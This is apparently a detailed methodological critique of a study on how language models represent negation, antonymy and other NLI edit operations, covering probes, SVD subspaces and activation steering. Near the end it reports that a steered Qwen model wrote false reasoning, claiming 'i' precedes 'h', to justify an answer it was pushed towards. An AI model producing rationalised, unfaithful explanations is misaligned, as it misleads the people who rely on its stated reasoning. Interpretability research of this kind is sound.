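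To see when the label appears, they applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream at each layer, as if the model had stopped there, and compared the scores for the label words. In Qwen3-1.7B and Phi-3, the scores hardly favoured the new label until 60 to 70 per cent of the way through the layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, this preference rose sharply only in the last quarter, while in Gemma it rose slowly, dipped and then rose steeply. The preference peaked at 86 to 94 per cent of the depth in all four models.

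Because the residual stream is a sum, Aljaafari and colleagues could also split the final score between the components that contributed to it. For most operations, attention contributed most in Phi-3 and the MLPs contributed most in Gemma. The two were fairly balanced in Qwen2.5-3B, and in Qwen3-1.7B the larger contributor depended on the operation. The models did not consistently favour any one operation's label earlier than the others. Aljaafari and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found a shared circuit, and they say that their method does not locate circuits.

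### Subtracting the average effect

One difficulty lies in the centring step. An appendix to the study describes each activation difference as

Δᵢ = δ + εᵢ,

where δ is the "operation effect" common to all examples and εᵢ is "instance noise" that averages to about zero. The average of the 300 differences is then an estimate of δ, and mean-centring subtracts it. By the study's own equation, SVD receives only the noise. In the made-up example, every negation moves the activation by 10 along the first axis, yet that axis is missing from negation's subspace. Without centring, SVD would choose the first axis, and negation's selectivity would be 100/10 = 10 instead of 2.25.

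Aljaafari and colleagues reply in effect that an operation can have two parts, a common shift and a structured variation around it that depends on the words and context. They keep both, and their steering experiments compare the average difference with the first SVD direction. The two are related, with cosine similarities from 0.46 for quantification to 0.81 for specification (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). This could happen if an operation moves activations in one direction by varying amounts, because centring would remove the average amount but leave the variation along that direction.

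The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open what varies. A set of 300 negations would vary in verb, topic and sentence length, but all would share the negation. A subspace of variation could therefore describe verbs and topics at least as well as it describes negation.

In another study they cite, *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) used averages differently, to look for directions that distinguish the language of a prompt. They calculated the average activation for each language, removed what the averages had in common, and applied SVD to the rest. The resulting subspace describes how the languages' averages differ. When they removed it from a model's activations, the model increasingly answered in English whatever the language of the prompt, which suggests that the subspace held information about language. Applied to the six operations, this method would give at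 most five directions along which the operations' average effects differ.

### Fitting and testing on the same examples

SVD picks the four directions that capture as much as possible of one operation's 300 centred differences. Those directions will usually capture more of these 300 differences than of any others, even if the 300 have nothing in common. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the general error as circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Aljaafari and colleagues avoid this error in the classification by keeping training and test examples apart, but they describe no such split for selectivity.

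A calculation with random vectors shows how large the effect can be. For 300 random vectors with 2,048 independent dimensions (the width of both Qwen models), the four directions that SVD finds would hold about thirteen times as much of those vectors' squared length as of new random vectors', so selectivity would be about 13 with no structure. Real activation differences are less susceptible because a few directions dominate them whatever the edit, and the measured ratios are far below 13. Still, a ratio above 1 is not evidence of a shared operation until someone repeats the measurement on new examples, though the calculation doesn't determine how much of a ratio such as 1.35 comes from fitting.

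The study's significance tests don't solve this problem. One appendix describes a comparison with randomly drawn subspaces, and another describes shuffling the columns of a table of how strongly each operation projects onto each subspace. The reported p-values run from 0.001 to 0.005. A fitted subspace should beat random ones, because those were never fitted to any data. Shuffling the columns doesn't help either, because it compares an operation's projection onto directions fitted to its own examples with its projection onto directions fitted to other operations' examples. A fairer test would divide the 1,800 differences into six arbitrary groups, fit a subspace to each and measure selectivity. Fitting each operation's subspace to half its examples and measuring selectivity on the other half would be better still.

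Selectivity also depends on how large an operation's differences are. Aljaafari and colleagues chose a ratio so that overall activation size would not matter, and scaling the differences for all six operations equally does leave the ratio unchanged. But doubling only the negation differences in the made-up example, without changing their directions, raises negation's selectivity from 2.25 to 9. Abstraction may therefore score highest partly because its edits change the activation more, and negation lowest because its edits change it less. Comparing the fraction of each difference that lies in the subspace would remove this influence.

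Random subspaces are an incomplete control for the probes too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports that a probe could similarly predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from BERT's activations after researchers replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers. It recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised network and comparing the results.

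Comparing the trained model with a randomly initialised one would be informative for the six operations because even a random transformer mixes information from earlier tokens into the last one. Inserting "not" would change the last token's activation, and a probe might recognise the change. The probe's accuracy on the random model would therefore reflect the words and the architecture, and any additional accuracy on the trained model would depend on something that model had learned.

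Aljaafari and colleagues say that accuracy is well above the random-subspace baseline, but the only baseline in the table they cite is the chance level of one in six. The random-subspace baseline they describe is an average over all layers, whereas the accuracies come from each model's best layer. A comparison at the same layer would be fairer.

### Words, lengths and early layers

The probes' task may have been easy, because every negation example contains a negation marker, as the prompt required, and every quantification example swaps one quantifier for another. A program that compared the two hypotheses word by word could identify most of these without a language model. Without such a text-only baseline, it's unclear how much the activations contribute to an accuracy like 95 per cent.

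Text written by language models is especially likely to contain words that give away the label. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a BERT classifier given only the hypotheses predicted the right label for 86 to 96 per cent of the pairs that language models had written, compared with 72 per cent for SNLI. A simpler classifier using only ten words scored over 60 per cent on each model's data. GPT-4 had written "swimming in a pool" and Mistral "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times each.

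In the six-operation data, Claude wrote the examples for each operation separately, in six batches with different themes. The operations therefore have different premises as well as different edits, and any phrase Claude used more often in one file could help a probe recognise that file. Taking differences removes some of this information, since the premise is the same before and after the edit, but some remains because the edit's effect on the last activation depends on the surrounding words. Applying all six edits to the same original hypothesis would be a simple remedy.

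Aljaafari and colleagues describe sentence lengths before and after the edits as nearly identical and take this as a sign that the edits don't systematically change length. The median length across all operations rises only from 8 to 9 tokens, but it rises by two for negation and abstraction, by one for quantification, and not at all for the other three.

A changed hypothesis has 4 to 6 tokens for antonymy and 8 to 15 for abstraction, so token count alone always distinguishes the two. Length could affect the activation differences because adding words moves the last token to a later position, and because changing one word out of five may alter the last token's activation more than changing one word out of ten.

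The layers at which the probes work best also suggest that they rely on words. Accuracy peaks at layer 1 in Qwen2.5-3B, and a probe on Gemma's residual stream reaches 99.9 per cent at layer 7, long before the scores for the label words separate. Comparing "hired" with "fired" and working out how the sentences relate should take several layers, whereas one round of attention can bring "not" to the last token. Some lead over the label would be expected even if the model used operations, since it should identify them before it chooses a label. The location of a peak is weak evidence either way, because accuracy rises early and then stays roughly level, so small fluctuations can decide which layer scores highest.

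Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted "not" also changes the syntax, that antonyms can differ in frequency or register, and that regularities in Claude's wording may remain. They say their controls limit these risks without eliminating them.

### Holding the label fixed

They paid more attention to the label, which they call a genuine problem of identifiability because each operation in their data has only one label. In one control, they trained probes to tell apart operations that share a label. A probe that could read only the label would do no better than guessing, which would score 33.3 per cent. Average accuracy was 53.9 per cent for the three contradiction operations and 65.5 per cent for the three neutral ones.

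These figures are hard to reconcile with the six-way results. Suppose a six-way probe identifies the operation correctly for 95 per cent of all examples. One can apply it to contradictions alone by ignoring its scores for the three neutral operations and taking the highest of the other three. This can correct some mistakes but can't create any, because a correct operation that scored highest of the six still scores highest of the three. The same holds for the neutral group. Since the two groups are equally large, the two within-label accuracies should average at least 95 per cent.

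The within-label probes have a reported average accuracy of 59.7 per cent. Even the best results among the twelve combinations, 68.7 per cent for contradictions and 78.0 for neutral pairs, average 73.4, below the worst six-way accuracy of 84.8. The within-label probes must have used different features, a different layer or a different procedure, and the description of this control doesn't name its features or layer. This control therefore can't show how much of the six-way accuracy comes from the label.

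The label alone cannot produce six-way accuracies of 85 to 99.9 per cent, because it identifies the operation only a third of the time. Wording is the more serious rival explanation, and within-label probes don't control for it.

In a second control, Aljaafari and colleagues used SVD to estimate a label subspace and removed it from the activation differences. This subspace accounted for 87.8 per cent of the variance in the differences and overlapped strongly with the operation subspaces (0.868 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap). Removing it raised average selectivity from 1.185 to 2.841. They conclude that operation-specific structure remains after the label subspace is removed and becomes more concentrated.

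The ratio can rise to about the reported 2.841 without any gain in information about the operations. Suppose an operation's own differences have 118.5 units of squared length in its subspace and the other operations' differences have 100, for a ratio of 1.185. If 90 units of each lie along directions common to all the edits, removing those directions leaves 28.5 and 10, for a ratio of 2.85, although the excess is still 18.5 units. Removing the dominant shared directions may also leave a noisier remainder, and fitting and testing on the same examples inflates selectivity most when the data are noisy.

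It's also doubtful that the label accounts for the whole 87.8 per cent. If the SVD ran on pooled differences from pairs with the same label, it would find the directions in which edits move the activation most, whether or not those directions separate contradiction from neutral. Fitting a subspace of the same size to a random mixture of pairs would test this. If that subspace captured nearly as much variance, the "label" subspace would mostly describe the effect of making any edit to a sentence.

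A further control compared the layers at which probes best predict the operation and the label. In Phi-3's attention output, probes predicted the operation best 39 per cent of the way through the model and the label best at 97 per cent. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-3B gave a similar result. In other combinations of model and component, including those in Gemma, the two peaks coincided, so Aljaafari and colleagues draw no general conclusion about the order.

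### Is "staff" neutral?

All of these controls depend on correct labels, but the neutral label for abstraction is wrong in ordinary positive sentences such as "The company hired new staff".

The problem extends beyond this example because the prompt defined abstraction as replacing a term with a broader one and required the result to be neutral. Aljaafari and colleagues also describe abstraction as reverse entailment and specification as forward entailment, the opposite of how MacCartney and Manning use these terms.

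Under the checklist, Claude had to reject any changed hypothesis that the premise still entailed. Claude could satisfy both instructions by using a downward monotone context such as "did not hire", or by changing something besides the noun. It may often have done the second, since replacing one noun with a broader one shouldn't lengthen a typical hypothesis from 9 tokens to 11. Some abstraction examples may therefore be mislabelled, as the published one is, and others may contain more than one edit.

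If a model correctly treats many of the abstraction examples as entailed, the within-label control fails for the neutral group, because the model no longer gives every pair in the group the same label. A probe that could only tell entailed from neutral pairs would recognise abstraction every time and guess between specification and co-hyponymy. Its accuracy would be (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or 66.7 per cent. The reported average for this group is 65.5 per cent. The match could be a coincidence, and some of the twelve combinations score higher than a label-only probe could, but the average does not rule out the label as an explanation.

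The same problem might help explain abstraction's high selectivity. If a model gets the logic right, the other five edits usually change its answer, while abstraction often leaves it at "entailment". Abstraction would then differ from the other edits because of the label.

Co-hyponymy has a milder version of the problem. Whether an example is neutral depends on the sentence around the edited word. Replacing "engineers" with "designers" is neutral after "hired", since a company can hire both, but in other sentences, swapping such words produces a contradiction. In two of MacCartney and Manning's examples, "Stimpy is a cat" contradicts "Stimpy is a dog", and "everyone was early" contradicts "everyone was late". Human annotators could check how many of the 900 neutral labels are right.

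### Crossing the form of an argument with its verdict

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) use logical arguments to separate a property from the answer. They gave models a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. They built four forms of argument from the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink" by having the fact affirm or deny either the first or the second half of the rule.

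| Fact | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The desk is cool | The desk is pink | valid |
| The desk is not cool | The desk is not pink | invalid |
| The desk is pink | The desk is cool | invalid |
| The desk is not pink | The desk is not cool | valid |

Neither property alone predicts whether an argument is valid. Half of the arguments with an affirming fact are valid, as are half of those with a denying fact, and the same is true of facts about either half of the rule. Every form also appears with a negative rule ("then it is not pink"), so a "not" in the rule doesn't predict validity either. The dataset contains 10,720 arguments, which use 14 families of wording and two vocabularies, one made of invented words.

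Linear probes could decode from the activations which half of the rule the fact concerned, whether the fact affirmed or denied that half, and whether the argument was valid. Accuracy was nearly perfect by layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B. Because of the crossed design, a probe for either of the first two properties can't succeed by using the verdict, though it could still use the words of the fact.

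Kean and Boix-Adsera also chose their subspaces differently, by replacing everything outside a small subspace with an average value and adjusting the subspace until the model's answers stayed nearly the same. They avoided the circularity in the six-operation study's selectivity ratio by then testing the subspace on new arguments, on three families of wording they had left out, and on the invented words. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one at layer 21 of Gemma. Removing only these directions reduced accuracy on the arguments to about chance but mostly preserved accuracy on multiplication and factual questions.

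Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret this as evidence of specialised machinery for logic. But the subspace may represent only the verdict, valid or invalid, which corresponds to the label in NLI. It has a small number of directions, and one direction can record whether an argument is valid but would have difficulty distinguishing four forms of argument. The directions also appear at about the layers where validity becomes easy to read. Kean and Boix-Adsera did test whether the subspace merely stored the answer symbols, by giving the models the same factual questions with "1" and "2" as possible answers and then with "A" and "B". This control doesn't rule out a stored verdict, because a model can represent "valid" before it has chosen a symbol for it.

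## Steering a model along an operation's direction

If a direction in a model's activations represents negation, adding it while the model reads "The company hired new engineers" should make the model answer as though it had read "The company did not hire new engineers". Aljaafari and colleagues use this method, called steering, to test whether the structure in their activation differences influences the model's answers. It does in three of their four models. But the answer they record is the label, which a direction for "contradiction" could also change. The lack of effect in the fourth model, Gemma, may only mean that the steering was too weak.

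### From activation differences to a push

The experimenter first picks a layer and reduces an operation's activation differences to one direction. The mean direction is the average difference divided by its own length. The SVD direction is the first of the four directions that span the operation subspace, so it follows the largest variation around the average. The model then runs on a sentence pair as usual, except that the experimenter replaces the residual stream h(l) at the chosen layer with

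h(l) + αv,

where v is the direction and α is the strength. The later layers continue from the altered vector, and the experimenter checks whether the answer has changed.

The made-up negations used earlier moved a two-number activation by (10, 3) and (10, −3). Their mean direction is (1, 0) and their SVD direction is (0, 1). Pushing an activation of (2, 1) with strength 5 moves it to (7, 1) along the mean direction or to (2, 6) along the SVD direction. Negation itself moves the activation by 10 along the first axis, so the push along the mean direction is half as large as that shift.

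Aljaafari and colleagues tested each direction by adding it for entailed pairs, where this should produce the operation's label, and subtracting it for edited pairs, where this should restore "entailment". The flip rate is the share of examples whose answer changes to the intended label. They tried strengths of 5, 10 and 20 at every layer and reported the rate at the best strength. For comparison, they steered with random directions of the same length.

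### Flip rates by model and operation

Each cell of the table gives the mean direction's flip rate, then the SVD direction's. The table omits Gemma, where both directions had flip rates at or near zero on every operation.

| Operation | Phi-3, adding | Phi-3, removing | Qwen2.5-3B, adding | Qwen2.5-3B, removing | Qwen3-1.7B, adding | Qwen3-1.7B, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.96 / 0.56 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.06 | 0.30 / 0.62 |
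| Antonymy | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.48 / 0.80 |
| Quantification | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| Abstraction | 0.58 / 0.14 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| Specification | 0.46 / 0.08 | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
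| Co-hyponymy | 0.16 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| Average | 0.53 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 0.39 | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.74 |

The success rates vary widely by model and by how the direction is computed. Adding the mean direction for negation made Phi-3 answer "contradiction" in 96 per cent of cases, but the same procedure worked in only 6 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-3B. For antonymy in Qwen2.5-3B, the mean direction changed every answer, while the SVD direction changed none. Neither kind of direction is clearly better overall. The mean direction did better in 20 of the 36 comparisons and the SVD direction in 13, with three ties. The average difference of 0.066 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157).

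A wrong sign could explain why, in Qwen2.5-3B, the SVD direction for antonymy fails in both tests (0.00 and 0.02) while the mean direction succeeds in both (1.00 and 0.92). SVD finds a line through the data but doesn't determine which way along it is positive, so (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally good answers. If the sign is wrong, adding and subtracting the direction both push the model away from the intended label. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) aligns the signs of such directions before using them. Aljaafari and colleagues don't describe this step, and their plot comparing the two kinds of direction shows only the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which omits the sign.

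Adding an operation and removing it also gave different results. In Qwen3-1.7B, the SVD directions averaged 0.08 when added and 0.74 when subtracted, and they outperformed the mean directions at removing each of the six operations. Aljaafari and colleagues infer that the directions that best produce an operation's effect are not the ones that best undo it. There may be a simpler explanation. Removal has the same target, "entailment", for all six operations, so any change that makes the model default to "entailment" would succeed on all of them, even if it did so by damaging the model's processing of the sentences. Results for the random directions could help rule this out, but the table of flip rates doesn't include them.

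Small differences between the rates mean little. Every rate is a multiple of 0.02, so each probably comes from about fifty examples. The SVD direction's higher rate on specification in Qwen3-1.7B (0.06 against 0.04) would then be a difference of three examples against two. Each direction also had 84 to 108 chances to score well, because it was tried at three strengths and 28 to 36 layers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from agreeing with whatever the user believes, guards against lucky settings by choosing each strength on half of the questions and testing it on mostly unseen ones. It also tests ten random vectors for comparison.

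The removal rates are also relevant to the doubtful "neutral" labels for abstraction. Removing abstraction changed the answer to "entailment" in every example, both in Phi-3 with the mean direction and in Qwen2.5-3B with the SVD direction. Taken literally, this means that neither model answered "entailment" for any of these examples before steering, although a model that reasoned correctly would have done so for the published example, "The company hired new staff". Most abstraction examples may be better than the published one, the models may have misjudged them, or the rate may leave out examples the models had labelled differently from the dataset. The models' accuracy before steering would help to decide between these explanations, but none of the study's tables includes it.

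### What a flipped label proves

If steering along a direction flips the model's answer, that direction can influence the answer. But the average difference for negation also includes the change of label, which might cause the flip by itself.

There is some reason to expect the label's share of the vector to produce most of the steering effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering with a difference of averages works where a concept already matches the words the model is about to output. In Gemma-2-2B, information about five kinds of fact was present at a middle layer, but steering was much more efficient at the layers where that information matched the output words. If the same holds for NLI, a vector is most likely to flip the label at layers where it already resembles the label.

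The variation between operations, however, is evidence against a single "contradiction" vector. In Qwen2.5-3B, the mean directions for antonymy, quantification and negation all aim at "contradiction", yet their rates were 1.00, 0.22 and 0.06. If all three were the same vector, they should have worked about equally well on similar examples. But the examples differed, because each operation has its own premises and antonymy's hypotheses are the shortest. Applying all three directions to the same entailed pairs would separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the examples.

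Successful steering with one direction also doesn't show that it is the model's only direction for an operation. For co-hyponymy in Qwen2.5-3B, the mean and SVD directions were nearly perpendicular at all five depths that Aljaafari and colleagues compared, but adding either one changed at least 98 per cent of the answers to "neutral".

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example of stronger evidence in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write the resulting state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal record of this bit at one position, without changing the written text, and checked which state the model predicted after the next move.

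If the edit had changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the altered bit. It did so in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in the other, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, which a push towards one fixed answer could not have caused.

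The equivalent test for NLI is to add a negation vector to neutral and contradictory pairs, where it should have a different effect from a vector that simply pushes the model towards "contradiction". Aljaafari and colleagues add their vectors only to entailed pairs.

### Interference between operations

The paper's own check against the label explanation measures interference, the extra share of flips that one operation's SVD direction causes in another operation's examples compared with a random direction. At strength 20, averaged over all layers and all four models, interference was highest for the specification direction on antonymy examples, at 0.112. Four other pairs were between 0.076 and 0.095, and the remaining 25 were at most 0.07.

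Low selectivity was not associated with greater interference. Specification, which had moderate selectivity, was the source of interference in three of the five largest cases, while negation, which had weak selectivity, interfered least with other operations (0.018 on average). Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that an operation with a fairly distinct subspace can still affect other operations when used for steering, and that the reverse can also occur.

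Aljaafari and colleagues also compared interference between operations that share a label and between operations that don't. In Qwen3-1.7B, average interference was 0.036 for operations with a shared label and 0.054 for those without. The corresponding averages were 0.007 and 0.001 in Phi-3, and both were 0.100 in Qwen2.5-3B. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that shared labels are not the main cause of interference.

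Whether that follows depends on which flips they counted. Their list of metrics defines the target as the label of the operation whose direction they add. If they add the specification direction to an entailed pair from the antonymy set, the target is "neutral", the label for specification, and not "contradiction", the label for antonymy. All six sets start from entailed pairs, so a direction that encoded only "neutral" would produce that label equally well in every set. The label explanation therefore predicts equal interference.

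The paper's argument works if the target is instead the label of the receiving set, here "contradiction". A direction for "neutral" would rarely produce that answer, so if labels drive the interference, it should be higher between operations that share a label. A separate appendix gives another definition, which counts flips to any label other than the target. Until it is clear which definition produced the numbers, the comparison can't be used as evidence for or against labels driving the interference.

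The low averages are also weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because they include Gemma, where steering didn't work, and layers where steering may have no effect on any example. Excluding Gemma raises the 0.112 average to about 0.15. Even a direction that flipped half the answers in a quarter of the layers, and none in the rest, would average only 0.125. The SVD directions are a poor choice for this test, since the antonymy direction in Qwen2.5-3B had no effect even on antonymy examples.

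Some of the directions for Phi-3 may also have the wrong sign. Twelve of its thirty pairs had interference above 0.07, but the average over all thirty was about 0.003. If both figures come from the same measurements, the other eighteen pairs must average below −0.04. Those directions therefore flipped fewer answers on average than random ones did, as directions with the wrong sign would.

### How hard to push

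Gemma had the highest selectivity and the lowest flip rates. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that its operations may be well organised but hard to control with a single direction. A simpler possible explanation is that the study used the same steering strengths (5, 10 and 20) for every model, although the models' activations differ greatly in size.

Their table of selectivity results gives the average size of an operation's own differences within its subspace, at the layer where selectivity peaks. In the residual stream, this is 1,879.5 for Gemma and 7.3 for Qwen2.5-3B. The values are labeled magnitudes, but the formula for selectivity uses squared lengths, and the ratios in the table match the selectivity scores. The values may therefore be squares, which would make the typical lengths about 43 and 2.7. Gemma's differences are larger by a factor of about 257 if the values are lengths, or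 about 16 if they are squares.

The next table compares the strongest push, 20, with the natural size on each reading. The last two columns give the average flip rate from adding the mean direction, and how many of the thirty operation pairs have interference above 0.07.

| Model | Reported size | Push of 20, if this is a length | Push of 20, if this is a squared length | Flip rate | Interfering pairs |
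|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,879.5 | 1% | 46% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 166.8 | 12% | 155% | 0.24 | 6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 24.4 | 82% | 405% | 0.53 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.3 | 274% | 740% | 0.57 | 20 |

The four models rank in the same order in every column. Those pushed harder relative to the natural size had more labels flipped and more interference between operations. With only four models, the match could be a coincidence, and the SVD directions break the pattern when used for removal. But the relative size of the push could explain both Gemma's resistance and the widespread interference in Qwen2.5-3B, even if the models organise the operations in the same way. Steering effects also fell substantially when Aljaafari and colleagues reduced the strength to between 0.5 and 2.

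The calculation has some gaps. The sizes come from one layer per model, but Aljaafari and colleagues steered at every layer, including earlier ones where Gemma's activations may be smaller. Their main text also says the mean direction is the average difference divided by its length, while an appendix describes it as just the average. If they used the undivided average, a strength of 5 would have added five times the average difference, and the steering in Gemma would have been too strong instead of too weak. The SVD direction has length 1 in either case, and steering along it also failed in Gemma.

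Other experiments have steered Gemma models with much larger vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used single-concept vectors with an average length of 4,664 in Gemma 3 27B, and multiplied them by four in most of its experiments. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tried strengths up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, because Qwen's activations were smaller. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer preferences of Gemma 3 4B itself, in its base version, by adding a single fixed vector. So a single direction can control this model on at least some tasks.

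Several 2026 studies avoid the problem by using relative strengths. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports each push as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to the length of the current activation, because one fixed strength would be negligible at some layers and overwhelming at others. But the length of the whole activation can be too large a unit. In the model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers, it was about seven times the natural difference between the two kinds of input, so a strength of 1 would have pushed the model far beyond anything in the data. For semantic operations, the average activation difference is a more natural unit, because a strength of 1 would then correspond to one operation.

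Using the same steering strength for every model can help create a false trend with model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. The effect seemed to grow steadily with size when they used one fixed strength and layer and measured the probability of the target word's first token. Correcting any one of these choices removed the trend. In their main test, they scaled the push to each model's activations, chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, and measured whether words about Paris became more likely than words about Tokyo. Steering still worked in every model, but they found no significant trend with size.

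Steering can also be too strong to be informative. Wu and colleagues found that the effect on the intended concept rose with steering strength, peaked and then fell as the model's output deteriorated. Shih and colleagues studied function vectors, which make a model perform the task shown in example prompts. They compared the vectors that steered successfully with the natural change in activation between a prompt whose examples demonstrate the task and one whose examples are scrambled. The vector was 77 times as long as the natural change for turning present tense into past in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long for translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Steering at the natural size had little effect. Replacing the activation at the steered layer with the one from the unscrambled prompt also had less than 2 per cent of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers.

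The vectors therefore worked without recreating the model's normal state during the task, at least at that layer. The pushes in Qwen2.5-3B were far less than 77 times the natural size, but the strongest were probably still several times too large. The model's flip rates of 1.00 would be better evidence if they held at a strength of one average difference.

### Why steering works on some examples and not others

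Even at a suitable strength, steering is often unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) steered Llama 2 7B with mean activation differences on 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Many vectors worked on average but had little effect, or the opposite effect, on some questions. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example lay further apart along the steering direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that simple measures of separation also correlate with steering success across model families.

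Aljaafari and colleagues could calculate the same measures from the data they already have. If the differences for negation are very similar to one another in Phi-3 but not in Qwen2.5-3B, that might explain why adding negation worked in Phi-3 but hardly at all in Qwen2.5-3B. It wouldn't show what the differences have in common. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax and shared words as well as in the intended concept. The differences produced by 300 insertions of "not" could be very similar because of the word alone.

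A failure to steer is even harder to interpret. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after slight changes to the tokens and layers used to extract the vector. In Braun's experiments, seven prompt wordings produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. So neither a low nor a high steering success rate is strong evidence about the particular direction used.

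Yu and colleagues built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. This steered the model toward whichever answer it had already given more probability, even when that answer was wrong. They propose that such vectors mostly encode how probable an answer is for the model, and only seem to encode correctness because models usually assign correct answers higher probability.

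Yu and colleagues didn't study NLI, but their result suggests how two operations with the same label could have different flip rates. The model's second choice might be "contradiction" for one set of entailed pairs and "neutral" for another, so the same push could flip the first set more easily. Reporting the probabilities of all three labels before steering would reveal this.

### Directions for accepting and rejecting

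The label explanation is more worrying because there is good evidence that models have a general direction for a verdict. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They took the direction along which the activations varied most at layer 28 of 48. A statement's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision, where 1 is perfect.

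Steering along this direction also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It shifted the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine what the model treats as good with what it treats as true. They found one in all eight models they tested.

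One of the eight was Qwen2.5-3B, which Aljaafari and colleagues also studied. When it judged statements about alphabetical order, positions along the axis predicted its own answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999) but the correct answers much less well (0.719), so the axis in this model follows the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Lu and colleagues chose layer 26 for this model, next to layer 27, where the selectivity of the semantic operations peaked.

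Steering along the axis also changed the model's stated reasoning. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to reason before answering and pushed it towards the wrong answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and their shared classification when pushed towards "yes". Because a steered model may find a reason to fit its new label, an explanation that mentions a negation is not good evidence that the vector carried negation.

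An axis from acceptance to rejection could produce many of the flips in the six-operation study. "Entailment" would lie at the accepting end, "contradiction" at the rejecting end and "neutral" somewhere between, so restoring "entailment" should be easier from "neutral" than from "contradiction". With the mean directions, removal restored "entailment" at average rates of 0.95 from "neutral" and 0.28 from "contradiction" in Phi-3, 0.71 and 0.63 in Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.45 and 0.35 in Qwen3-1.7B. The rate was higher from "neutral" in all three models, but the difference was large only in Phi-3. With the SVD directions, only Phi-3 had a higher rate from "neutral".

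But "one axis" overstates what Lu and colleagues found. They defined a separate truth axis from the statements about letters, and the statements' positions on the two axes correlated at 0.995 in Qwen2.5-14B. The axes themselves had a cosine similarity of only 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees, so they share a component but each also has a large part of its own. The positions can still correlate this closely because the statements in one task differ mainly along a single line, from accepted to rejected, and any axis that is not perpendicular to this line puts them in nearly the same order or its reverse.

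In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) found a similar overlap in a task closer to NLI. They gave ten models two-premise arguments, some logically valid and some not, with conclusions that were true or false in the real world. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 60.9 per cent of those with a false one, such as "Some dogs are cats".

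At each layer, Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated a validity direction from arguments the model classified as valid or invalid, and a truth direction from single statements it classified as true or false. In the two models they describe in most detail, the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64 in the late layers where steering worked. Adding the truth direction could change whether a model classified an argument as valid, and adding the validity direction could change whether it classified a statement as true. They added each vector at its natural size, which makes these changes more convincing than those produced by very large vectors. Across models and prompts, greater similarity between the directions correlated with a stronger tendency to confuse validity with truth. They report similar patterns in all ten models, including those from the Gemma 3 family.

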